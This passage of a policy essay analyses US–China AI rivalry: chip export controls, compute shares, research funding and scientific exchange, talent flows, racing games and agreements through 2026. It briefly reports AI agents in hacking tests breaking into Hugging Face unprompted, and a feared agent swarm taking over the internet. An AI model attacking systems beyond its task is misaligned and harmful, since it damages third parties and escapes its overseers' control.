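| American real income | −0.06% | −0.05% |
| Chinese technology in computers and electronics | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| American technology in computers and electronics | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| Chinese research in computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| American research in computers and electronics | −1.1% | −1.0% |

In the model, the controls make both countries poorer. Almost all of China's loss comes from slower technical progress. With technology held fixed, a 30% tax would cost China only 0.03% of its income. South Korea and Taiwan each gain 0.11%.

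In computers and electronics, the industry that includes chips, Chinese research falls and American technology improves slightly under the 100% tax. In the other five industries, Chinese research rises or holds steady under the 30% tax. These results complicate the usual summary that controls slow both countries. In a revised version, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) tested the model against the export controls themselves and again found that they slow technical progress in both countries.

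China loses more than six times as large a share of its income as America does, so a government that cares about relative gains may still want the controls. In Grieco's formula, the 30% tax is worthwhile for Washington if the weight it puts on the gap with China is more than about 0.18 times the weight it puts on its own income.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the best American taxes and tariffs on trade with China. They found that if the US government cares only about American income, it should subsidise computer exports to China by 65%, because the larger market stimulates American research. American income then rises by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. When they assumed that the government also wanted China to be poorer, and gave that goal a weight of one tenth, they calculated taxes of up to 500% on many exports. America then gained 1.43% and China lost 1.05%.

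Those numbers do not fit the stated weight. At a weight of one tenth, the extra harm to China is worth about 0.75 points of American income (a tenth of 7.54), but the policy costs America 2.52 points. Washington should prefer the policy to the subsidy only if the weight is more than about one third. The calculation may have found a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. This weakens the paper's evidence that a mild dislike of China's gains justifies a ban.

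All three models cover taxes, which raise money for the government that imposes them, whereas a ban raises none. Of the chip controls, only the 25% payment on H200s works much like an export tax. The models also treat an advanced product mainly as something to learn from or as a cheaper input. A lab that cannot get H200s loses the ability to run experiments, and Amodei's argument depends on that loss.

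### How sales would change each country's compute

Kahl (2026) estimates that American firms have about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. If the world's stock equals 15 million H100s, roughly what Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, American firms have the equivalent of 10.5 million, Chinese firms 1.5 million and everyone else 3 million. An H200 counts as one H100 because its processing score is the same. At the reported price of about \$27,000 each, the \$2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to about 90,000 chips. Reuters put Chinese companies' orders for 2026 at over 2 million.

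| | American share | Chinese share | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sales | 70% | 10% | 7.0 |
| China buys 90,000 H200s | 69.6% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
| China buys 2 million H200s | 61.8% | 20.6% | 3.0 |
| American firms get those 2 million instead | 73.5% | 8.8% | 8.3 |

The sales that took place hardly changed the balance, but filling the orders would have more than doubled China's compute. The last two rows contain the same number of chips, so China's gain in compute between them equals America's loss. If Nvidia could make the 2 million chips only for Chinese buyers, filling the orders should instead be compared with the first row, and American firms would have a smaller share of compute but the same number of chips.

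These figures exaggerate the effect of selling 2 million H200s today, because the world's stock has grown quickly since 2025 and newer chips are several times faster. They also leave out the chips Huawei would make. A three-to-one American lead would still be large, but American firms would need their chips to serve customers around the world as well as for research.

### Which claim each side needs

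Almost nobody in this dispute has to assume that the world total is fixed. That assumption is roughly true of the chips available in a given month, but not of what people do with them.

Amodei's argument depends on something close to winner takes all, because it works only if a temporary advantage in compute becomes a lasting military one. A more modest supporter of controls need only believe that losing ground to China in hacking or weapons could make the United States less safe in absolute terms, and that controls slow China's military enough to justify what they cost American companies. Such a supporter should be willing to relax the controls on older chips as the frontier advances.

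Huang argues that the controls leave America worse off in absolute terms because it loses sales and research. So far that loss is easier to find among the makers of chip-making machines than at Nvidia. Lutnick and Sacks argue for selling chips so that the world runs on American technology. Their argument also depends on a form of winner takes all, because it works only if customers are locked in. If Chinese developers can switch to Huawei as soon as its chips are good enough, selling to them now gives America little lasting influence.

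An economist can oppose the controls for making both countries poorer without relying on any of the four claims, but has to show that the relative gain is worth less to Americans than the income they give up. By Ma and colleagues' figures, Americans give up 0.06% of their income, or about \$18 billion a year in an economy of \$30 trillion.

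## Research funding and scientific exchange, 1957 to 2026

Governments use export controls to slow a rival down. A frightened government can also fund more research to speed up its own progress. That research often helps other countries too, because their scientists can use much of it. But the same fear makes governments reluctant to let the rival's scientists into their laboratories.

### Sputnik and the laboratories it paid for

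On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Sputnik could do little more than send a radio signal, but the Soviets had designed its rocket to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds military research. It had also passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about \$1 billion for student loans, fellowships and teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Congress raised the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research, from \$40 million to \$134 million. By 1964 federal spending on research and development had reached almost 2% of national income.

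The fear behind this spending was exaggerated. By late 1961, satellite photographs showed that America had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. The research was still useful. ARPA's experimental computer network began running in 1969 and grew into the internet, which Russians and Chinese use as well as Americans. Even critics of talk about a race between nations admit that it helps secure funding. A 2021 opinion article published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the idea of overtaking other countries in AI faintly ridiculous, but conceded that national competition is "great for selling politicians on the importance of government investment".

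In January 1958, a few months after Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange researchers, students and artists. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* says the United States protected a few sensitive areas in those years and kept other channels open, partly to see what its rival could do. Some of the scientists who had worked together across the Iron Curtain later helped their governments through difficult issues, according to *Finding Safe Zones for Science* in Issues in Science and Technology.

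The United States had been less careful with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 it withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It then kept him from leaving until 1955, when it let him go to China. There he led the country's missile programme.

### From the CHIPS and Science Act to the cuts of 2025

In the contest with China, the closest American equivalent to the Sputnik laws was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It provided \$52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly as subsidies for factories, and companies that took the money had to promise not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The act also restricted scientific exchange by denying federal research money to scientists in foreign recruitment schemes such as China's Thousand Talents programme.

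Congress did not provide much of the science funding that the act authorised. The act authorised about \$15.6 billion for the NSF in 2024, but Congress provided only about \$9.1 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the foundation's budget by 57%, to \$3.9 billion, while protecting AI and quantum computing. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided \$8.75 billion for 2026. The NSF had already cancelled many existing grants, including nearly 400 in the first wave, according to Meicen Sun's *Winners Can't Take All in AI* (2025).

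New AI programmes began alongside the cuts. In July 2025 the NSF and its partners announced \$100 million for AI research institutes. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools built on the supercomputers and data of the Energy Department's laboratories.

China's central government raised its science budget by 10% in 2025, to about 398 billion yuan (\$55 billion), and in January of that year China set up a state AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. It plans to increase national research spending by more than 7% a year from 2026 to 2030. These figures cover either all of science or investment in companies, so they are a poor measure of public spending on AI research. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) puts that spending in the United States at \$2.45 billion in 2021 and an estimated \$3.1 billion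 in 2024. China publishes no such total. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated in 2019 that China had spent between \$2 billion and \$8.4 billion in 2018, too wide a range to show which country was ahead.

All these sums are tiny beside the \$650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres. But governments pay for research that companies neglect. Modern AI is based on neural networks, and Geoffrey Hinton's research on them depended for years on Canadian public grants, when few companies were interested. American companies have earned most of the money from this research, though Canada paid for much of it.

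### Why each country spends too little, and what rivalry changes

Canada's experience shows why governments underinvest in research. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 90 to the country that pays for it and 30 to a rival that learns from it. The world would gain 20, but the country that pays would lose 10. The 30 that goes abroad is a quarter of the total benefit, about the share Coe and Helpman estimated for the largest economies.

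| | Home country | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither funds a project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the home country funds one | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| Each funds a different project | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both fund the same project and share the benefit equally | −40 | −40 | −80 |

Both countries do better if each funds a different project than if neither funds anything, but each would rather wait and learn from the other. Fear of falling behind can solve this problem. If each government believes that keeping up with its rival is worth an extra 15, both will fund their projects and end up better off, even if the fear was groundless.

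Fear can also lead both countries to fund the same project, which is the worst result in the table. The Soviet Union spent heavily on its own Moon rocket, but all four test flights failed between 1969 and 1972. Duplication can still be worthwhile when success is uncertain. If each attempt has an even chance, a second one raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. At a cost of 100, the second attempt adds 125 on average for an invention worth 500, but only 60 for one worth 240. Secrecy makes duplication more common, as when DeepSeek had to work out how to train a reasoning model after OpenAI had already done so.

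Grieco's formula for relative gains shows why the same fear leads governments to keep research secret. When the home country funds the project alone and publishes the results, it values the project at $-10 - 40k$, where $k$ is the weight it puts on the gap with its rival. If it keeps the results secret and the rival gains nothing, the value is $-10 - 10k$. Any government that cares about the gap therefore prefers secrecy. If the project would instead leave the rival 30 worse off, as a better way to find its submarines might, the value is $-10 + 20k$, and the government funds it whenever $k$ is above one half. So a government that fears losing ground will fund weapons more readily than open science. Open science did well after Sputnik partly because Congress saw general strength in mathematics and physics as part of the country's defence.

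### Tax credits or tariffs

In the late 1970s American firms were losing ground to Japanese and European ones. The share of US patent applications that came from American applicants fell from 70% in 1975 to about 55% in 1985. Congress responded to the foreign competition in 1981 with a tax credit for research. *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* (Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti, 2018) uses a model to compare the credit with tariffs.

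In the model, one American and one foreign firm compete to make each product, and each does research to improve its quality. A firm can export only if its product is better than its foreign rival's by enough to make up for the costs of trade. Suppose each improvement raises quality by 10%, and a foreign product must be more than 25% better before anyone imports it. A firm then has to be three improvements ahead to export, because two raise quality by only 21% and three raise it by 33%.

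Firms do the most research when one more improvement would win them a market. A firm three improvements behind has lost its customers at home and can win them back with one improvement, which Akcigit and colleagues call defensive innovation. A firm two improvements ahead can start exporting with one more, which they call expansionary innovation. They found the same two peaks in research effort in American patent data.

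A tariff weakens the defensive motive. If it raises the required advantage from 25% to 50%, the foreign firm needs a lead of five improvements. The American firm that was three behind gets its customers back without inventing anything, and those customers have to use a worse product. If foreign governments retaliate, American firms that were close to exporting also lose their reason to improve.

Akcigit and colleagues fitted the model to the late 1970s and found that raising tariffs by 20% would have made Americans better off by at most 0.2% of consumption over the first decade, because profits stayed in the country. After that, the losses from weaker innovation outweighed this gain. The increase in research subsidies, from about 5% of research costs to 19%, was worth about 0.9% of consumption over 30 years, and a larger subsidy would have been better over that period. If other countries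 would not retaliate, the best policy combined tariffs with large research subsidies. If they would, the best policy was to keep trade as free as possible.

Part of the 0.9% came from profits that American firms took from foreign ones, as in the earlier models of subsidised aircraft. Other large economies hardly changed their own research subsidies at the time, and if they had, America would probably have gained less. The rise in American patenting after 1981 is also weak evidence for the model, because in 1982 Congress set up a new appeals court that made patents easier to defend. But the subsidy's benefits don't depend on taking profits from anyone, because it also makes American firms invent more, and foreigners can buy or learn from the results.

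### What the investigations did to science

By the late 2010s American and Chinese science depended heavily on each other. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found that among papers in the most-cited 5% of journals, about half of China's had an author who had worked in the United States, and about a third of America's had an author who had worked in China. Sun cites a study of five million AI papers in which joint American and Chinese work had more impact than either country's own. This does not prove that working together helps, because the best scientists may find foreign partners more easily. A sudden change in American policy provided a better test.

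In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, asked universities to look for foreign money that scientists had failed to report. By July 2021 the resulting investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The department brought 77 cases under the initiative before ending it in 2022.

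*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all from other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers, and their papers received about 10% fewer citations. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was widest in fields that relied most on NIH money and on partners in China, which makes the investigations the likely cause.

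Many of these scientists also changed what they studied. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found that American scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal money a year than similar scientists who had worked with other countries. Those who moved to new topics lost less, except in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. Gang Chen of MIT, whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Some scientists may have received less because they stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, found that some, especially engineers and computer scientists, were considering avoiding federal grants.

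The damage extended to people investigators were unlikely to suspect. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used online CVs to follow 129,223 doctoral students and identified ethnically Chinese students by their names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Most of those who stayed away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries rather than stayed in China. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive.

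The change began two years before the China Initiative and was stronger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute it more to a hostile mood than to any particular rule. Their evidence is limited because names are an imprecise guide to ethnicity and scientists who post CVs online are not typical. If their explanation is right, ending the Initiative could not by itself have brought the students back.

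China's own losses seem to have fallen more on researchers who had worked with Americans than on those who had relied on American papers. Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the first group's citations fell by 6%. Flynn and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had relied on American papers with those who had relied on British ones, and found little difference in output. Both findings can be right, because researchers can keep reading published papers even when their co-authors are afraid to answer emails. Harry Collins had seen the same difference between reading papers and working with people in laser laboratories.

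Aghion and colleagues calculate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the American measures, compared with the 60,000 it actually published. That estimate assumes that losing an American partner reduces a Chinese scientist's output by far more than the partner's share of a paper, as it did among the researchers they studied. Across all journals, the loss was only about 4%. More Chinese scientists than Americans had partners in the other country (146,000 against 99,000), so China probably lost more in total.

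An American official who cares about relative gains could count this as a success, but it did not stop China's rise. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's yearly output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and that 82% of the 2025 papers had no foreign co-author. The average impact of such papers rose from 15% below the world average to about level with it. Geng, Wu and Chen (2025) also found, in *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions*, that Chinese collaboration at home and with non-Western countries grew rapidly after the Initiative began.

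### Where AI researchers work

Moving people between countries is closer to zero-sum than sharing papers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
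| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The table probably exaggerates China's lead, because some of the best researchers at closed American labs no longer publish at conferences. It is clearer that more researchers have moved from China to the United States than the other way. In 2025, 30 Chinese-trained authors worked in the United States for every American-trained author in China, down from 46 in 2022.

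Most Chinese researchers who come to America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in America and ten had gone back to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. So even an official who sees talent as strictly zero-sum has a reason to admit Chinese researchers, because Chinese labs cannot hire the ones who stay.

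But the few who return may matter most. In 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. The 80 who had worked or studied in the United States were the most cited, and most of them were now in China. Keeping such people out of the United States would not have stopped DeepSeek, since more than half of the researchers whose careers are known had never worked outside China.

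American policy has nevertheless become more restrictive. The Trump administration introduced a \$100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas in September 2025. China, meanwhile, has created a visa for scientists and offers large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But political controls and strict data rules still deter many foreigners from working there. The Quincy Institute warns that broad American barriers would solve this problem for Beijing by sending it researchers who would have preferred America.

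### What research security prevented

Supporters of tighter rules reply that the studies of lost papers and citations measure only the harm the rules do. Successful deterrence is hard to see, because a spy who never gets into a laboratory leaves no record. The danger is real, and Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that American policy was partly a response to corporate espionage and to Chinese pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also draws civilian research into military projects. Qian, in *U.S. and China Just Set New Road Rules for Science Collaboration*, says this has made Washington fear that any joint research could help the Chinese army.

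Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, cites a 2025 House of Representatives committee investigation that found about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions linked to China's defence industry. The Pentagon was therefore helping to fund work with researchers linked to a military it was preparing to deter. The papers were public, but their Chinese co-authors also gained the practical know-how that papers leave out.

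In the best-documented case of a prevented theft, the authorities relied on ordinary police work. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to get designs for jet-engine fan blades from an engineer at GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, seven months before the China Initiative began. In the clearest AI case, the authorities acted too late to prevent the theft. Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files from Google while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Both cases involved companies rather than universities.

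There is less evidence from universities. Only a small share of the Initiative's cases included charges under the espionage law. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was the most prominent academic convicted by a jury. His crimes were lying about Chinese payments and failing to report income, and in 2025 he took a post at a Chinese university.

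The Strategist, published by an Australian defence think tank, concludes that research-security policies are working, because joint technical research between the two countries has declined since 2019. The decline shows that the policies reduced contact, but not how much of the lost contact was dangerous. Some of it involved life scientists studying diseases, and some involved engineers working on missiles.

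The United States faced the same choice with the Soviet Union. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviets were acquiring a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities or open publication. The Reagan administration decided in 1985 to keep basic research open wherever possible and to classify the work it needed to protect. A similar rule today could bar Pentagon-funded researchers from working with China's defence laboratories. It would cover more than half of the papers the House committee objected to without affecting a cancer researcher's work with Chinese partners.

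### Computing power for domestic researchers

Governments also compete by reserving computing power for their own people. Since January 2024, an American pilot programme has offered free computing power and data only to academics in the United States. The European Union's "AI factories", built around public supercomputers, serve only European users. About 17 Chinese city governments promised start-ups vouchers for time in state-run data centres. Aaronson calls such policies AI nationalism and argues that they can harm other countries, as currency and tariff policies did in the 1930s when governments tried to create jobs at their neighbours' expense.

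Aaronson accepts that the computing programmes were not meant to distort trade, and they probably do little harm. A chip in a European supercomputer is unavailable to a Brazilian laboratory, but Brazilians can use whatever the Europeans publish. Brazilian buyers may also benefit if subsidies make AI services cheaper, just as airlines gain when governments subsidise aircraft.

Dependence is a more serious problem. Poorer countries need AI to keep their exports competitive, so they have to pay companies in the few countries that can afford to develop it. Advisers to the Australian government have warned about relying on a small number of mostly American companies, and the Dutch government has warned of "strategic dependencies".

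Some smaller countries have responded by pooling their resources. Ten European countries share LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that they might not have built separately. Japan has opened its data-sharing schemes to foreign companies. Singapore has concentrated on AI talent, and both of its main universities are now among the top 20 institutions in Carnegie's count of AI researchers. Some countries also build on free models from larger ones. AI Singapore, a national programme, develops models for South-East Asian languages. Its earlier versions used American models, but in 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

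## Agreements between rivals, 2023 to 2026

Countries that share a supercomputer or a free model benefit from each other's work. Rivals that share nothing can still benefit from an agreement that protects both from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Nobody had told them to attack it. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

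The United States and China can therefore compete for power while both wanting careful testing and quick warnings. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thought it would be "very difficult to take aggressive action together", because both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also want AI to help them compete globally. The difficulty depends on what each country could gain by racing while the other holds back.

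### Two games

Suppose each country can either race to develop AI or restrain its development, for example by testing models thoroughly before using them. The first number in each cell is what the home country gets, and the second is what its rival gets.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Home country races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In the table, a country does best to restrain if its rival restrains (4 instead of 3) and to race if its rival races (2 instead of 0). If $p$ is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so restraint is better when $p$ is above two thirds. Two governments that each think the other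 is 60% likely to restrain will both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both restrained.

If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each government now does better by racing whatever its rival does, even if it is certain the rival will hold back, so both race and again end up with 2. Neither game is zero-sum, because their combined payoff is 8 when both hold back and 4 when both race.

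People who expect leads to be short and accidents to cross borders will think a lone racer gains little, which makes AI a stag hunt. People who believe that the winner takes all will put the lone racer's payoff far above 4. Concern about relative gains can also make racing alone worth more than 4. In Grieco's formula, a government gives a weight $k$ to the gap between its payoff and its rival's. In the first table, a lone racer gets 3 and its rival gets nothing, so the government values racing alone at $3 + 3k$. If $k$ is more than one third, it prefers this to the 4 it would get from joint restraint.

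The best choice also depends on how dangerous racing is. If a government believed that two racing countries would probably cause a catastrophe that left each with −1, then in the first table it should hold back whatever its rival did.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. In a race, they write, players compete for something that only one can have and that neither can stop the other from getting. AI models are nonrival but excludable, meaning that many people can use the same model but its owner can deny access, as OpenAI did to users in China. The reward for cooperating, in their view, is partly the gain from trade in AI and partly the prevention of mistakes, such as a military escalation after one side overestimates the other.

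Their argument works better for mistakes than for AI in general, because neither country gains from misreading a false alarm. Whether a technology is nonrival doesn't determine which game it creates, since that depends on the payoffs. For example, a model that is very good at hacking is nonrival, but a country that had the only one might gain a great deal by using it.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a more dangerous contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has been careless, its AI may cause a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so $e$ measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

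With two teams that know each other's abilities, the result is simple. Let $s$ be the leader's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. Let $\Delta$ be its head start, measured so that dropping every precaution is worth 1. The follower can overtake only by lowering its own precautions to just under $s - \Delta$, which is also about what it could expect to get by winning. If it stays behind, it expects $s(1-e)$. It therefore stays behind as long as

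$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the head start is 0.2 and hostility, $e$, is 0.8, the leader can maintain a precaution level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the head start or halving $e$ lowers that chance to 50%. A policy that widens the leader's head start therefore makes the race safer unless it increases hostility by at least the same proportion.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities, because teams that know they are close in ability take the fewest safety precautions.

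### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration did not commit them to specific action. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva the following May.

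In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either government, because neither had announced any wish to automate that decision. It was still useful, since a country is less likely to automate its own response if it expects its rival not to.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a much broader arrangement, a World AI Cooperation Organization possibly based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization might help poorer countries, but it would also give China a large role in writing the rules.

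The US and China returned to direct talks in 2026. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported in July that China's foreign ministry wanted to carry out what it called an important consensus between the two leaders. On 24 September, as Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

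The visit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's account added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

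Washington was willing to exchange warnings with China but not to accept common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

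Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

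The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, to lead the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November Washington announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met.

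*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The main result on AI was a promise about its military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this promise that Bessent gave in one interview. The broader version is that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and the narrower is that AI should not act alone in "major military actions".

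Both versions go further than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the narrower one could still allow a single drone to choose its own target. Neither government has explained how the new promise will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

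On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Kratsios had ruled out something close to independent oversight in September.

### The plan to slow down

None of these agreements calls for slower AI development. Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown on 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

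Amodei does not want to stop training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
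3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The plan also relies on chip controls. Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. He argued that without an American lead, a slowdown might let Chinese companies pull ahead.

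The size of the lead shows why Amodei wants both. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. The public American lead was about three months in December 2026. If American labs worked at half speed and Chinese labs did not slow down, the lead would disappear after six months, and American labs would have gained only three months of extra time.

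The real margin is probably somewhat longer, partly because Chinese labs that learn from American models would slow down too. But a delay of a year or two requires China to slow down much more, either because it agrees to or because it lacks chips.

Other American executives supported at least part of this. Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's development in September and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump was less worried about speed and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

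### Replies from Beijing and from American hawks

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observed that the ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as White House policy. The ministry's reading was more reasonable than it seemed, since two months later Washington did restrict the rental of chips abroad.

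The state newspaper Global Times asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

Xiang identified a weakness, although the two aims do not contradict each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But Amodei's chip limits would hold China back whether or not it cooperated, so they give China little reason to slow down further. The limits may also make China more hostile, which in the model makes the race more dangerous.

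Elliot Leavy (2026) criticised the plan from the other side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that a country can win either by making the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superhuman AI first, and that the plan endangers both. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy noted that users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

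The conflict with open weights is real, but it matters less to national power than Leavy suggests, because Alibaba earns nothing from a download itself and the user can switch to another model. Leavy's second argument assumes that the first country to reach superhuman AI would gain a lasting advantage and could control what it had built. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

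### An offer China might accept

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries.

The stag hunt table shows how such a threat could work. If both countries race, China gets 2. A slowdown that kept it in second place might be worth only 1 to China, so it would refuse. If tighter controls reduced the value of racing to 0.5, China would do better to accept the slowdown, but it would have a reason to break the deal as soon as it could make enough chips of its own. A deal worth 3 to China would be more likely to last, because China would still prefer it to racing once it had those chips.

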